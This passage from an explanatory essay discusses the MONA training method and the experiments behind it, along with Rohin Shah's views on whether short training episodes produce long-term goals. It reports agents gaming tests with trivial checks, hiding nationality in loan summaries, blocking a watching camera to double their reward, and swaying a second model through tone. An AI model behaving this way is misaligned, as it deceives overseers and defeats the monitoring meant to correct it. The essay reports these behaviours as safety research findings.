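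*MONA* reports three experiments, each comparing the method with ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very easy tests, and code that passed them without solving the whole problem | Lower scores in training, but better code according to separate tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
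| Push one of two blocks into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera, then push in both blocks for double the reward | Push in one block, as intended |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, that agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's performance hardly changed.

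A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries, but this penalty probably did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information. The model seems to have avoided the subject before this training began. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding the final decision can teach hidden communication, but it isn't good evidence that a monitor's penalties do.

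The camera task shows the effect of horizon length most clearly. As the researchers increased the number of steps ahead that training took into account, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But even with very inaccurate estimates, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

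These are small demonstrations. The two tasks with language models had only two steps each, and the camera task used a simple grid without a language model. All three were much shorter than the deployments in which late harm would appear.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained to plan ahead. In the programming and loan tasks this was desirable, because the extra reward came from cheating. But MONA also makes it hard to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. The researchers' example is a move the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer scoring it in advance would probably have discouraged it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

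MONA also can't correct a bad action that earns its reward in a single step. This matters for late-onset harm because many of the habits that cause it require no plan. The coding shortcut earns 1 immediately, so MONA would still reinforce it unless the overseer foresaw the later harm and reduced the approval score by more than 1. An overseer who understands software upkeep could do this for a skipped update. If nobody expects the harm, MONA leaves it out of training, just as training on short episodes would.

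One might try to improve the overseer's forecasts by observing what happens next. When the researchers tested a version of this in the loan task, a second model with fixed weights finished the job, and its result determined the approval score. The cheating returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the second model's decision. Follow-up coding tasks might similarly reward an agent for leaving hints that help the next agent pass the tests without making the code easier to maintain.

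For this reason, *MONA* argues against relying on hindsight feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities. Yet hindsight feedback reduced harmful advice in the shopping study. Feedback based on outcomes is more useful when overseers often fail to foresee ordinary damage, but feedback based on forecasts is safer when an agent is capable enough to manipulate the outcomes that determine its reward.

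### Are training episodes too short to teach long-term goals?

Rohin Shah leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper. He doubts that training will produce ambitious long-term goals by default. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he acknowledged that developers might accidentally train models to deceive them, but he expects reinforcement learning to cover "a week or a month at most", not a year. Wiblin, the host, puts the present limit at a week in his episode summary.

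Shah predicts that a model trained this way will cheat when cheating gives it a high score by the end of the week. A plan to take over the world would need a goal that extends far beyond a week. He accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules this out. He considers it plausible enough to justify a lot of safety work, but doesn't think people should expect it by default.

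Shah's argument will become weaker if developers lengthen training episodes to match the increasingly long jobs that companies are building agents for. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which summarizes a Wired report, OpenAI has tested a mode in which its coding agent keeps working until someone puts it "to sleep", creating follow-up tasks for itself and continuing them across sessions. But longer deployments don't necessarily mean longer training episodes, since a developer can train an agent on tasks that take an hour and then let it work for months.

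A large difference between the two lengths would support Shah's argument about long-term goals and make harm that appears late more likely. An agent that has learned to do whatever scores well after a week has little reason to seek power over the following year or to prevent an outage in five months. Shah expects researchers to see many of the problems behind dangerous goals early enough to work on them, but they would have less warning of a habit whose harm takes months to appear.

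### Choosing a horizon

*MONA* describes a compromise between counting rewards only one step ahead and counting them all the way to the end. Training counts the real rewards for a fixed number of steps, M, and then adds the overseer's estimate of what will follow. In the shortcut example, setting M to 60 would count ten steps of harm, or 2 in total, against the gain of 1. Training would discourage the shortcut even if the overseer knew nothing about it, and would not directly reward plans whose benefits come after step 60.

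The limit isn't perfect, because rewards after step 60 still affect how the agent learns to act at later steps, which can change the results of its earlier actions. The researchers expect this indirect effect to be less dangerous than training on the whole episode, but they describe it as hard to predict.

Choosing M also requires some idea of when the harm begins. A limit of 50 would still reward the shortcut, while a limit of 200 would allow much more planning than the developer needs to correct the shortcut. Scoring the state the agent leaves behind can reduce the number of steps required. For example, a check for overdue updates can penalize neglected upkeep in an episode that ends the same day, which gives the agent a reason to do the upkeep without having to pursue anything months away. This works for a harm the developer already knows how to detect, but an unfamiliar one may first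 appear in a deployment that has run longer than any training episode.
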